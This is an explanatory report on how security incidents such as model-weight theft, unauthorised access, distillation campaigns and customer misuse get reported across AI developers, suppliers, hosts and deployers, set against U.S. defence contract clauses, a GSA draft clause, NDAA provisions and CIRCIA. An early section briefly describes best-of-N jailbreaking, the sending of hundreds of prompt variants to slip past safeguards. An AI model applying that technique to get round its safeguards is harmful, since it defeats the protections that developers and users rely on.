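# Reporting AI security incidents, including model theft, across developers, suppliers and deployers

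## Who is in an AI supply chain and what a reporting duty consists of

When someone breaks into a company, copies its files or abuses its service, a law or contract may require the company to send an incident report to a government agency, a customer or a supplier. Companies that build and sell artificial intelligence must follow many of the same reporting rules as other companies, and since 2024 the European Union and several American states have added rules specific to AI. Much of the concern is about a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, even without the permission of the company that trained it.

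Many firms handle a model between training and use, and a break-in at one may matter most to another that cannot detect it.

### From training to use

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found about 9,700 organisations involved in developing or deploying AI. They describe more of a network than a chain, since one company may sell cloud computing, train models and distribute applications. Their coverage is densest around the large providers and omits private deals, so it is probably weakest for small suppliers.

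Take one model. The developer, the company that trains it, buys examples and human judgements from data and labelling contractors such as Scale AI and Mercor. Its engineers build the training and serving software partly from components that outsiders write. Before release, testing contractors probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The developer then runs the model on its own systems, or delivers a copy to a host, a cloud company whose machines run it for customers. A reseller may buy access and sell it on. A deployer puts the model to work in its own product or business, and an end user types a prompt and reads the answer. (The labels shift between documents. The EU AI Act, for one, calls the developer a "provider".)

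What a small supplier holds depends on its contract. The entries for such firms below are what their work ordinarily requires.

| Party | What it holds | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Data or labelling contractor | Training examples; logins to the developer's tools | Break-ins on its own machines |
| Software component maker | Source code; the keys for publishing updates | Tampering with its code, but seldom where the code runs |
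| Testing contractor | Early access to the model; test results | Its own testers' queries |
| Developer | Weights; account records; prompts and answers on its own service | Patterns across its direct customers |
| Host | A working copy of the weights; server logs; sometimes prompts and answers | Access to its machines and traffic through them |
| Reseller | Customer names; billing records; access keys | Who bought access and how much they used |
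| Deployer | Access keys; its users' records; sometimes its own copy of the weights | What its product did with the model's answers |
| End user | Their own prompts and answers | Odd or harmful behaviour, at first hand |

A model's developer may have no access to the systems that host it. On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models, AWS copies each model into accounts that its own staff run. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. If an intruder got into such an account, AWS would have records that the developer lacked.

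Prompts matter because some abuse shows up only across many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns are also visible only across many requests. Since June 2026 Anthropic has therefore required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, with exceptions for some customers. Anthropic holds this data for its direct customers, while the cloud company holds it for customers who use Bedrock or Google's cloud.

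InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described a compulsory setting that sent Bedrock customers' prompts to Anthropic for human review. AWS's *Data retention* now lists it as a legacy setting under which Anthropic receives nothing and AWS may review the prompts itself.

Two newer designs again change who can see signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a plan to store monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, in phases from autumn 2026. Alerts also go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different system that OpenAI was testing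 in August, in which OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it. On these descriptions, if a bank employee abuses Claude, the bank might be the only party whose staff see the warning. OpenAI would at least know that something had happened at one of its customers. A law that requires "the developer" to report may therefore put the duty on a company that has no information about the incident.

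*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at legal responsibility. Developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use the models, and the users who do know that may never hear of the failure modes. The firms in between adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Confidentiality prevents some knowledge from being shared, and some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so nobody knew of them beforehand.

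Automated monitoring does not catch every incident either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The analysis covered production incidents, a much wider class than break-ins, so the figure is only a rough guide for security incidents.

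### Four kinds of incident

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts copying a model through queries as a form of model theft. For reporting, it helps to distinguish this copying from other forms of model theft, because the evidence turns up in different places.

Weight theft is the copying of a model's weights without the owner's permission. For example, an employee of a host might move the files to a private drive. The host's storage logs may show the transfer, but after that the copy runs on machines that nobody in the supply chain can monitor. Weights have leaked before, including from people the developer had trusted with them. Unauthorised access to a restricted model is a less serious loss. For example, a developer might offer a model to forty vetted organisations, and a stranger might get in with a tester's password. The stranger looks like the tester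 and can obtain answers, but not the weights, until the developer cancels the password.

In a distillation campaign, a rival copies a model by querying it, without needing to break in. For example, the rival might open several thousand accounts, ask millions of questions in violation of the terms of use, and train its own model on the answers. Each account may look ordinary, and only a party with the logs of many accounts can see the pattern. A customer or deployer can also misuse a model without stealing or damaging the developer's property, as when a paying customer has it write code for an extortion scheme. The victim is outside the supply chain and may never learn that a model was involved.

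Gekker and colleagues find that established response procedures already fit data leaks and privacy breaches but largely do not fit model theft. Several of these researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since they work for firms that sell AI security services, but the mismatch is easy to see when one breaks a reporting duty into its parts.

### The parts of a reporting duty

Suppose a fictional fifteen-person firm, Tern, makes the software that an AI developer uses to monitor its servers. Tern's engineers have a login to the developer's systems so they can make repairs. On 1 June, a thief uses malware to copy that login from an engineer's laptop. On 10 June, the engineer finds the malware and Tern tells the developer. On 12 June, the developer's staff establish that someone used the login to reach a server that stores the model's weights, but they cannot tell whether anyone took the weights.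 A hosting company runs the same model with the same monitoring software, and a hospital uses the model through that host. Tern also has two other developers as customers.

A reporting duty must first specify who has to report. If the law names only developers, Tern has no duty to report to the government, and any obligation to report has to come from its contract. Contracts usually create this obligation through a flow-down, which requires a contractor to put the same duty into its subcontracts. Without one, what the developer knew on 10 June depended on Tern's willingness to tell it.

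The next part of a reporting duty is the trigger, the event or degree of harm that makes a report compulsory. A rule about unauthorised access would apply to the break-in from 10 June at the latest. A rule about confirmed theft might never apply, and a rule about injury would apply only if somebody got hurt. California's definition of a critical safety incident, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, has an injury requirement, for example. Its clause on weights covers access or theft "that results in death or bodily injury".

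A reporting deadline has a length and a starting point, but people tend to quote only the length. If Tern had three days to report, a deadline counted from the theft would have passed on 4 June, before anyone knew about it. Counted from Tern's discovery, the deadline would be 13 June, and from the developer's finding, 15 June. Some deadlines also vary with the harm. For serious incidents under the EU AI Act, Sidhu and colleagues give two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise.

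It matters who receives the report. An agency can warn other firms, but only the developer can cancel Tern's login on its servers and search its own logs. A duty to tell one of them doesn't ensure that the other is told.

Tern knows how the thief got in and the developer knows which server the thief reached, but neither could write a full account on 10 June. The European Commission's draft template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, allows for this. The first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause is left to a final report. Under frameworks from the OECD and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the initial report would contain much more analysis, which a firm of Tern's size could hardly supply. The Commission's template also doesn't define its "end date", which could mean the day of the repair or the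 day the harm stopped, and the harm from stolen weights may never stop.

Notifying other firms in the supply chain is separate from reporting to an authority. In Cen and colleagues' terms, Tern is upstream of the developer because it supplies something the developer needs, and the hospital is downstream of both. The host needs a warning because it runs the same monitoring software. Tern's two other customers need one because their logins may have been on the same laptop. If Tern and the developer tell only an agency and each other, all of these firms are left in a visibility gap, where they can neither observe the incident nor expect anyone to tell them about it.

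The last part of a reporting duty is protection for the reporter. Tern has the most to lose by reporting, because its report is also evidence of its own poor security. Aviation is the standard model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the reporter and the removal of identifying details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American aviation reporting includes limited immunity from enforcement. These protections would help Tern with a regulator, but they would not necessarily stop the developer from dropping it as a supplier, which is likely to worry a firm of fifteen people more.

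### Sharing, reporting and response

Debates about these duties often treat three activities as one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes them in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026).

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among several parties. It is usually voluntary and not tied to any one event. The Forum's members have had an agreement of this sort since March 2025. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a government body that a defined event has happened, given within a set time and generally required by a law or an agreement. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it. In Tern's case, sharing is developers regularly exchanging information about malware aimed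 at suppliers, reporting is the notice to an agency, and response is cancelling the login, isolating the server and checking for copies of the weights.

The distinction between reporting and sharing is sound but incomplete. Tern's call to the developer on 10 June is not a report under the Forum's definition, because the developer is not a government body, and it hardly counts as sharing, because a specific event prompted it. Yet without that call, the developer might not have searched its logs. In a supply chain, incident reporting has to include notice to other companies as well as to the state.

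The Forum draws practical advice from its scheme. Legislators should define reportable events narrowly, leave near misses to voluntary channels, and set deadlines that allow for thorough analysis. Firms will share less, it argues, if joining a sharing group can set off a duty to report. Its members would carry many of the duties in question, so they have an interest in light ones. (The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST two days later that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.)

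Sidhu and colleagues cite an opposing CSET proposal to make reports compulsory for all incidents, including near misses, and a related argument that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. The Forum's worry about a flood of useless reports is a fair objection. Its point about deadlines is weaker, since a short first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the Commission's approach, gives early warning before the analysis is finished. The Forum is also right that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to act on reports. An agency that receives Tern's notice on 10 June can't act on it if nobody is free to read it.

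The same four questions apply to each law, incident and proposal in the cases that follow:

1. Who could see the incident first?
2. Whom did a law or contract require someone to tell, and by when?
3. Whom did they in fact tell?
4. Whom did they leave out?

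## The reporting clause for United States defence contractors

Since 2015 the U.S. Department of Defense has required suppliers of every size to report computer break-ins under clause 252.204-7012 of its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). A firm accepts the clause by signing a contract that contains it, and must copy it into some of its subcontracts. The clause is older than the laws on frontier AI, so there is evidence, though not encouraging, of how firms behave under it.

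### What a contractor has to do

The Department puts the clause into all its contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf items. In practice, the reporting duty applies to contractors that handle "covered defense information" or provide transport and logistics that the Department has designated as critical to moving and supplying its forces.

Subpart 204.73 of the DFARS, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, sets two conditions for information to count as covered defense information. First, it must be unclassified but subject to government controls, either because it is technical information with a military or space use or because it falls in another category of a federal registry. Second, either the Department must have marked it and given it to the contractor, or the contractor must have collected, developed, received, used or stored it in support of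 work under a contract. A marked drawing of a missile part from the Department would count, and the contractor's own test results for that part might too.

Several firms wanted the duty to cover only information that the Department of Defense had marked. In its final rule, the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), the Department accepted an obligation to mark the information it provides, but left contractors to recognise which of the information they produce is covered.

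Contractors must report a "cyber incident", defined as actions through a computer network that compromise a system or its information, or have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on either, according to a 2023 legal note on JD Supra. Reporting therefore doesn't depend on proof that anyone took anything. The incident must affect covered defense information, a system that handles it, or the contractor's ability to provide the critical support, according to *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

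After discovering an incident, the contractor looks for signs of what the intruder reached, such as particular servers, user accounts and files. It has 72 hours from discovery to report through a web portal to the Department's Cyber Crime Center. The form asks about the effect on covered defense information, whether the attack succeeded, and which military programmes it touched. Firms need an approved digital certificate to use the portal, though there are other routes for those without one. (CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting by critical infrastructure, could require a second report of the same event.)

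After reporting an incident, the contractor must also send the Department a copy of any malware it has found and isolated. It must keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting, so that the Department has time to ask for them. On request, it must hand over storage media or give investigators access to its systems and equipment.

Many contractors keep their data with a cloud company that has no contract with the Department. The 2016 rule requires the contractor to ensure that this company meets a security standard equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, part of the federal scheme for approving cloud services. The cloud company must also comply with the clause's terms on incident reports, malware, preserving media, forensic access and damage assessment. The contractor must get the cloud company to agree to these requirements, which may be hard for a small firm to negotiate.

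The DFARS gives limited protection to firms that report incidents. A report "shall not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" of inadequate security. The contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, must consult the Department's cybersecurity staff before judging the firm's compliance. The officer may still weigh the incident in an overall assessment. The JD Supra note warns that this could lead to a poor performance rating. It could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act if the firm misrepresented its security when it won the contract. This protection is much weaker than the non-punitive treatment offered in aviation, and it gives the least help to firms whose security was worst.

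### Only a number goes up the chain

A contractor must include the clause in a subcontract when the work will involve covered defense information or operationally critical support, as ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* sets out. The contractor decides whether the information a subcontractor needs is still covered, and can ask the contracting officer if unsure. If the contractor wrongly leaves the clause out, every firm further down the supply chain may have no duty to report.

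Small suppliers complained about the cost of the clause's security requirements before the Department of Defense finished the rule. The Department replied that information does not lose value when it moves to a contractor, whatever the contractor's size. That is a good argument for requiring the same standard of protection, but a small supplier may still lack the staff to meet it.

A subcontractor reports directly to the Department, just as the prime contractor (the firm that signed with the Department) does. The portal assigns the report a number, which the subcontractor gives to the firm above it. Each firm passes the number on until it reaches the prime. Subpart 204.73 does not require them to pass on the report itself.

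Reporting directly to the Department protects the subcontractor's business. Incident reports can contain trade secrets, the locations of facilities and other details that would help a competitor, and a prime contractor on one project may be a rival bidder on the next. The Department must protect these details from unauthorised release, and the outside forensic specialists it hires face limits on how they use them. Direct reporting also prevents a prime contractor from delaying or softening a subcontractor's account.

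The disadvantage falls on the prime contractor, whose own systems may be at risk. Suppose that the developer that buys monitoring software from Tern, the fictional company in the previous section, has a defence contract. Tern's engineers handle some covered defense information during repairs, so the developer has put the clause into Tern's subcontract. When an engineer finds the malware on 10 June, Tern has until 13 June to report it to the Department. Tern then gives the developer the incident report number.

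From the number, the developer learns only that something has happened at Tern. To shut the thief out, the developer needs to know that one of its logins has been stolen. Tern may say more, and the developer could have required more in the contract. The JD Supra note recommends that subcontractors report to the prime as well as through the portal, but the recommendation isn't binding. If Tern sends only the number, the developer might not search its logs on 12 June, and its own 72 hours would not begin until it found something.

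The clause doesn't require Tern to warn the host, the hospital or its two other developers. It also doesn't require anyone to pass information down the chain, so if the thief had broken into the developer first, the developer would have had no duty under it to tell Tern.

The Department itself could pass on the warning. According to GAO, the Cyber Crime Center posts contractors' reports to a classified network and gives copies to the agency responsible for contractors' security. It also publishes an aggregated report on an unclassified site. The aggregated report may help a firm improve its defences, but it arrives too late for the firm to cancel a stolen login.

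### Missed intrusions at Transportation Command

The best-documented failure of contractor reporting predates the current clause. U.S. Transportation Command depends on private airlines and shipping companies to move American troops and equipment around the world. In 2010 it began adding its own reporting clause to contracts. By August 2013 the clause covered more than 80 companies, and the command had received two reports, both from companies that thought the clause didn't require those reports.

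These figures come from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, published in 2014. The committee identified about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events aimed at the command's contractors in the year from June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by "advanced persistent threats", a term for sophisticated attackers often linked to governments. Investigators attributed all 20 to China. The command knew of two. (The report's introduction says one, but its summary and conclusions say two, as does the committee's announcement, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*.)

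To find out why, the committee questioned 11 contractors about the first part of 2013. Eight knew of no intrusions, though some may have gone undetected. The other three had found 32 intrusions in total, including one from that August. Advanced attackers were behind 11 of the 32, and the command had heard of one of those 11.

Each of the three contractors had a different reason for not reporting intrusions. One firm had suffered 24 of the 32 intrusions, but the reporting clause in its contract was an option that the command had never exercised. The second firm believed that the clause covered only one network, which a subcontractor ran. When the committee asked it to check, the firm found contract documents on several of the subcontractor's networks and on its own systems. The third, an airline, judged that none of its four intrusions was reportable, but it still reported one.

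Part of the trouble was the wording. The first sentence of the clause referred to intrusions that "affect" the Department's information. The command meant any intrusion into a system where that information was stored or in transit. Contractors took it to mean intrusions that had altered or removed the information, and none of those the committee discussed the clause with read it as the command did. The clause also asked firms to report intrusions that appeared to come from an advanced persistent threat, but some firms could not recognise one. The FBI told one contractor by word of mouth that its attacker was an advanced persistent threat, but the contractor still couldn't confirm that the incident met the contract's definition.

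Even under the command's own reading, an attacker could break into some airlines' commercial networks years before a crisis and stay there without triggering any duty to report. These airlines had promised their aircraft for a war but flew almost no military flights in peacetime, and so held little military information. They accounted for more than half of the long-range passenger capacity that the committee examined, as measured by the programme's points system.

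Other parts of the government already knew of nearly all the 20 intrusions, so better reporting by contractors would not have been enough. The FBI, two defence investigative agencies and the Cyber Crime Center each knew of some. The Cyber Crime Center had learned of ten successful intrusions at six of the command's contractors, but the command knew of only one of them. The agencies often didn't realise that a victim worked for the command. The command didn't give the FBI a list of its contractors until January 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over. Some officials also believed that the rules forbade them to share victims' names. The committee found no such rule, although officials sometimes needed permission first.

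So contractors and federal investigators saw the intrusions first, and the command was left out even though the clause named it as the recipient. Flow-down to subcontractors could not have fixed this, because the information was not passed from one government office to another.

Congress responded to the committee's findings with new legislation. Gillis reported in *Hackers enter systems of TRANSCOM contract carriers* that a provision required the Department to designate "operationally critical contractors" and tighten their reporting duties. The present DFARS clause therefore covers incidents that affect a contractor's ability to provide critical support, as well as those that affect information. This closes part of the gap, but a quiet intrusion that has not yet disrupted anything might still fall outside the clause. During the rulemaking, firms objected that they couldn't tell what the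 Department would count as critical support.

### Late and incomplete reports after 2015

The broader clause produced more reports. GAO counted more than 1,500 mandatory reports from September 2015 to the end of 2021, and 4,371 voluntary ones about lesser activity. That is about 240 mandatory reports a year. The JD Supra note puts the number of defence contractors at more than 100,000, but many of them hold no covered information, so the low number of reports doesn't prove that firms are hiding incidents. GAO's sample included only reports that firms submitted, so it can't be used to measure how many incidents went unreported.

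The reports that did arrive were often late. GAO estimated from a sample that firms sent 51% of them more than four days after discovery, although the limit is three. They sent 20% more than twenty days after. Many of the reports also left out important facts:

| What the report should tell the Department | Estimated share with no clear answer |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack succeeded | 55% |
| Whether it affected covered defense information | 21% |
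| Which military programmes or systems it involved | 20% |

All of GAO's estimates have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points.

Some of the delay comes from the word "discovery", which the clause doesn't define precisely enough. Officials at the Cyber Crime Center told GAO that some firms start counting the reporting period only after an internal review has confirmed the incident, which can add several weeks. Tern could likewise treat the malware as a suspicion on 10 June, confirm it on 1 July, and claim that a report on 4 July was on time.

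Firms also disagree about whether what they have discovered must be reported. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network-management software. Several defence companies found the code on their systems but didn't report it, because they had not seen it run or seen any data leave. This seems wrong, since the clause's definition of an incident includes potentially adverse effects. It was also harmful, because the attack came through a shared supplier, and people would identify the supplier as the source from early sightings at separate firms.

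The Cyber Crime Center has no power to enforce the reporting deadline, because enforcement is up to the contracting officer for each contract. The officials said that they would usually rather have a complete report than a quick one, and that expecting full information within three days was unrealistic. This partly supports the Frontier Model Forum's case for longer deadlines. But company representatives in GAO's discussion groups thought three days was reasonable for a first report if it didn't need much detail.

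Follow-up reporting was the weak point. GAO estimated that only 11% of reports had a follow-up, and officials said that firms sometimes ignored their questions. This suggests that the fuller account after a short first notice needs its own deadline and an office with enough staff to chase it.

GAO also found a problem similar to the one at Transportation Command. Some contractors connect directly to the Department's network, and separate military cybersecurity teams monitor those connections. The teams' process for reporting incidents did not include the Cyber Crime Center, whose officials did not know the reports existed. The Department agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to find ways to get more complete and timely reports from companies.

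### Does the clause cover a stolen model?

The DFARS definitions don't mention model weights, so whether weights are covered defense information depends on the model and on how it became part of a defence contract.

A contractor may "use" a general-purpose model in its defence work, which arguably satisfies the link to a contract. But the weights must also be information that the government controls, and the weights of a model that a developer trained with its own money and sells to anyone generally are not, unless export rules or some other federal control applies to them. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download without restrictions, they can't be controlled technical information, because the definition excludes information that is lawfully public.

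The answer probably changes if the developer trains the model further on controlled data, such as the results of missile tests. A thief might be able to use the new weights to recover some of that data or reproduce what it shows. The definition gives data sets and software code as examples of technical information, and there is no obvious reason to treat weights differently when they have a military use. A developer in this position shouldn't rely on its own reading of the definition. The Department could remove the doubt by stating in the contract that the weights are covered.

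Weights can also bring a report about indirectly, because the clause protects systems as well as information. If the developer keeps an ordinary model on a server that also holds covered defense information, a break-in at that server is reportable whatever the status of the weights. If the same model sits on a separate research cluster, a thief could copy it from there and the clause would not apply. The loss to the developer, and perhaps to national security, would be the same in both cases. (A later section works through a weight theft in full.)

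It is also uncertain which AI models the exemption for off-the-shelf items covers. Federal purchasing rules define such an item, roughly, as a product sold in substantial quantities on the commercial market and offered to the government without modification. A standard model that the Department buys as a file and runs on its own computers might qualify, but a version tuned for the Department would not, because tuning modifies the product.

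Access to a model hosted by its developer or a third party looks more like a service than a product. The DFARS prescribes the clause for commercial services and exempts only contracts that are "solely" for off-the-shelf items, so hosted access is probably outside the exemption. A contract that combines an unmodified model with custom integration work would also fail the "solely" test. These are interpretations of the text, and a contracting officer might disagree.

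An AI company is most likely to come under the clause through its customers' prompts. Suppose an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer pastes a controlled drawing into a hosted model and asks for a stress calculation. The AI service is now storing or processing covered defense information for a contractor, much like any outside cloud provider. The manufacturer should have checked beforehand that the service met the FedRAMP-equivalent standard and would cooperate after an incident. If someone then breaks into the service's prompt logs, the manufacturer has to report it, but it depends on the AI company to discover the breach. In this example, the clause protects the drawing, and any protection for the model is incidental.

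The clause fits distillation poorly because a rival that distils a model may never compromise a system in the ordinary sense or access military information. A customer's use of the model for extortion falls outside the clause unless the victim is a defence contractor.

### New contract terms for AI suppliers

Two federal efforts would add terms about AI directly to contracts. The first is a draft clause for contracts that supply AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for agencies across the government, released it in March 2026.

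The draft had a wider trigger than the defence clause. It covered "any confirmed or suspected incident", using the definition in a 2014 federal security law. That definition includes threats to the confidentiality of any information or information system, as well as violations of security and acceptable-use policies. The theft of model weights would seem to count even if the thief never accessed government data. Because the draft covered suspected incidents, a firm would also have had less room to delay reporting until it finished an internal review.

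The contractor or its "service provider" had 72 hours from discovery to file a report with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and notify the contracting officer. It then had to provide daily updates until the incident was over. For incidents involving government data, both firms had to keep logs and forensic images for at least 90 days.

The draft defined a service provider as a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system but is not a party to the contract. Agencies often buy AI through resellers, so the developer of a model may have no contract with the government. In that case, the draft made the reseller responsible for the developer's compliance, but it let either company report an incident and did not require them to tell each other. Each might assume that the other had reported, or the developer might report and leave the reseller unaware of an incident for which it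 was responsible.

The draft also gave the government ownership of any model customised for it and required contractors to treat such models as the government's confidential information. Theft of a customised model's weights would then be a loss of government property.

GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA had put off adding the clause to its main purchasing schedule and extended the comment period to 3 April. GSA published a revised, narrower draft on 17 June. The law firm PilieroMazza says the new version applies only where a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will process government data. According to a digest by PubKGroup, it exempts incidental use and AI embedded in commercial products, but keeps the 72-hour notice.

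The revision also deals more directly with the supply chain by naming four roles (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider) and requiring contractors to pass the relevant duties to subcontractors that fill them. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the terms can reach companies outside the main contract. This improves on a clause that refers only to "the contractor", because the contractor may be unable to see a break-in.

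Flow-down works only where there is a contract. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade body, told GSA that the duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strong objection, because a contractor can download such a model without dealing with its developer, so it has no contract through which to bind the developer, who also can't observe what happens to a copy on someone else's machines. In that case the duty should stay with whoever operates the copy.

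GSA described the June text as a draft for comment before any further action, such as formal rulemaking, so some commentary overstates its status by calling it a proposed rule. Govly's *GSA Seeks Comment on Draft Clause for Safeguarding Data* (2026) gives 3 August as the deadline for comments. A supplier has no duty under the clause until GSA adopts it and puts it into a contract.

The second effort is already law, though it consists mostly of instructions to the Department of Defense. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, and then to amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" so that contractors must follow the framework.

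Section 1513 resolves the question that the older clause leaves open, because its definition of covered technology expressly includes model weights, along with source code, training data and testing software. The section lists theft of AI systems among the risks that the framework must address, and "incident reporting procedures" among the practices. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems and must give them protection similar to that of national security systems. The section applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under an agreement with the Department, a point that the law firm note *CMMC for AI?* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) also stresses. A host with such an agreement would therefore have its own duties, beyond any that a developer had negotiated.

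Congress left the Department to decide what the reporting duty requires. Section 1513 doesn't say which incidents contractors must report, how soon or to whom, or whether a host must tell the developer when someone copies the weights. The Department must also weigh the benefit of tighter security against the harm of slowing AI development. The framework has no fixed deadline, but the Department had to update Congress on its progress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026.

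A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a security policy for the Department's AI within the same 180 days and a report on current practice by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in the Department's AI security and recommend any further powers or money the Department needs. It was still to come three weeks before the deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

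## Reporting rules for critical infrastructure in the United States and the European Union

Laws on critical infrastructure (services such as power, hospitals, banking and computing that a country can't easily do without) apply to whole sectors, whereas the defence clause applies to a firm only through a contract. The main American law on critical infrastructure has not yet taken effect. The European Union has two in force, NIS2 and DORA, and a third EU law, on product security, has its own reporting requirements. None of these four laws mentions model weights.

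### What the American law would require

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It requires firms to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements do not apply until CISA issues a final rule that defines which firms must report and which incidents count as substantial.

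CISA proposed incident reporting rules for critical infrastructure in April 2024, then missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026 for the final rule, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, just after a third target had passed, and the review was still pending on 11 November (MeriTalk, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes that only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA until the rule takes effect. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027. The government has not released the final text, so what follows describes the proposal, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure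 Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024).

The proposal covers a firm in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors if it is too big to count as a small business in its industry or if, whatever its size, it meets a sector-specific test. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. About 72,000 of them are defence contractors and subcontractors that already report under the DFARS clause.

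Information technology is one of the sectors, so the proposal would almost certainly cover a large developer or a large host. It would also cover a small developer that knowingly supplies software or services to the federal government, and any firm that sells software with privileged access to computing resources. Tern's monitoring software probably has such access, so Tern would have to report even though it has only fifteen staff. Whether a deployer is covered depends on its own business. The proposal covers banks, and hospitals with 100 or more beds, but not a small advertising agency that uses the same model.

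An incident is substantial if it leads to any one of four results:

1. A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the firm's systems. In other words, someone saw, altered or blocked what they shouldn't have.
2. A serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations, such as a higher risk that a water plant releases a dangerous chemical.
3. A disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services.
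4. Unauthorised access to its systems, or to non-public information in them, by way of a compromised cloud company, managed service provider (an outside firm that runs a customer's technology) or other data host, or by way of a supply chain compromise.

The result must actually have happened. CISA says firms typically wouldn't have to report blocked phishing attempts, or missing passwords that they cancelled before anyone used them. The defence clause is wider on this point because it also covers potentially adverse effects.

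CIRCIA's timing rule improves on the defence clause. The 72 hours begin when a firm "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, even if it hasn't confirmed the cause. The firm could not delay the start until it had finished an internal review, as some defence contractors do.

The first report must describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attacker used, the firm's defences and its response, as far as the firm knows them. It must also include a sample of any malware the firm has. The firm must promptly send another report whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over. The firm must keep logs and other evidence for at least two years, compared with 90 days under the defence clause.

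If CISA suspects that a firm has failed to report an incident, it can request information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it. If a firm does report, the public can't obtain the report under freedom of information law, and regulators can't use it as evidence in enforcement. Balonis told Poireault that these protections don't cover the underlying incident or anything a firm hands over under subpoena. A regulator could therefore still act against Tern over its poor laptop security, even if Tern had reported the incident.

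### Access through a supplier

The fourth result is the most relevant to AI supply chains and has the lowest threshold, because any unauthorised access through a supplier is enough. The first two results require a "substantial" loss or a "serious" impact, and CISA reads a similar threshold into the third.

CISA explains that a compromise of this kind can do national damage even when the effect on each victim is small. It cites SolarWinds and the attack on Kaseya, whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. Its examples of reportable incidents include unauthorised access caused by a tampered software update, "even if no known data exfiltration has been identified". The defence companies that did not report SolarWinds because they had seen no data leave could not give that reason under CIRCIA if the code had given someone access to their systems. If the code had sat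 unused, they might still have an argument for not reporting.

In Tern's case, the developer would have nothing to report on 10 June, when it learned that a thief might have one of its logins. On 12 June it found that someone had used the login to reach the server holding the weights. That is unauthorised access through a supplier, so the developer would have to tell CISA by 15 June, even if it didn't yet know whether the thief had copied anything. Whether Tern counts as a managed service provider makes little difference, because "supply chain compromise" is broad enough to include the break-in at Tern.

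Tern would probably have to file a separate report by 13 June, because the thief took privileged credentials from its laptop and CISA suggests that even brief access to such credentials can be a substantial loss of confidentiality. But the report would concern Tern's own systems. A supplier has no duty to report an incident's effects on its customers unless those effects are bad enough to disrupt the supplier's own business.

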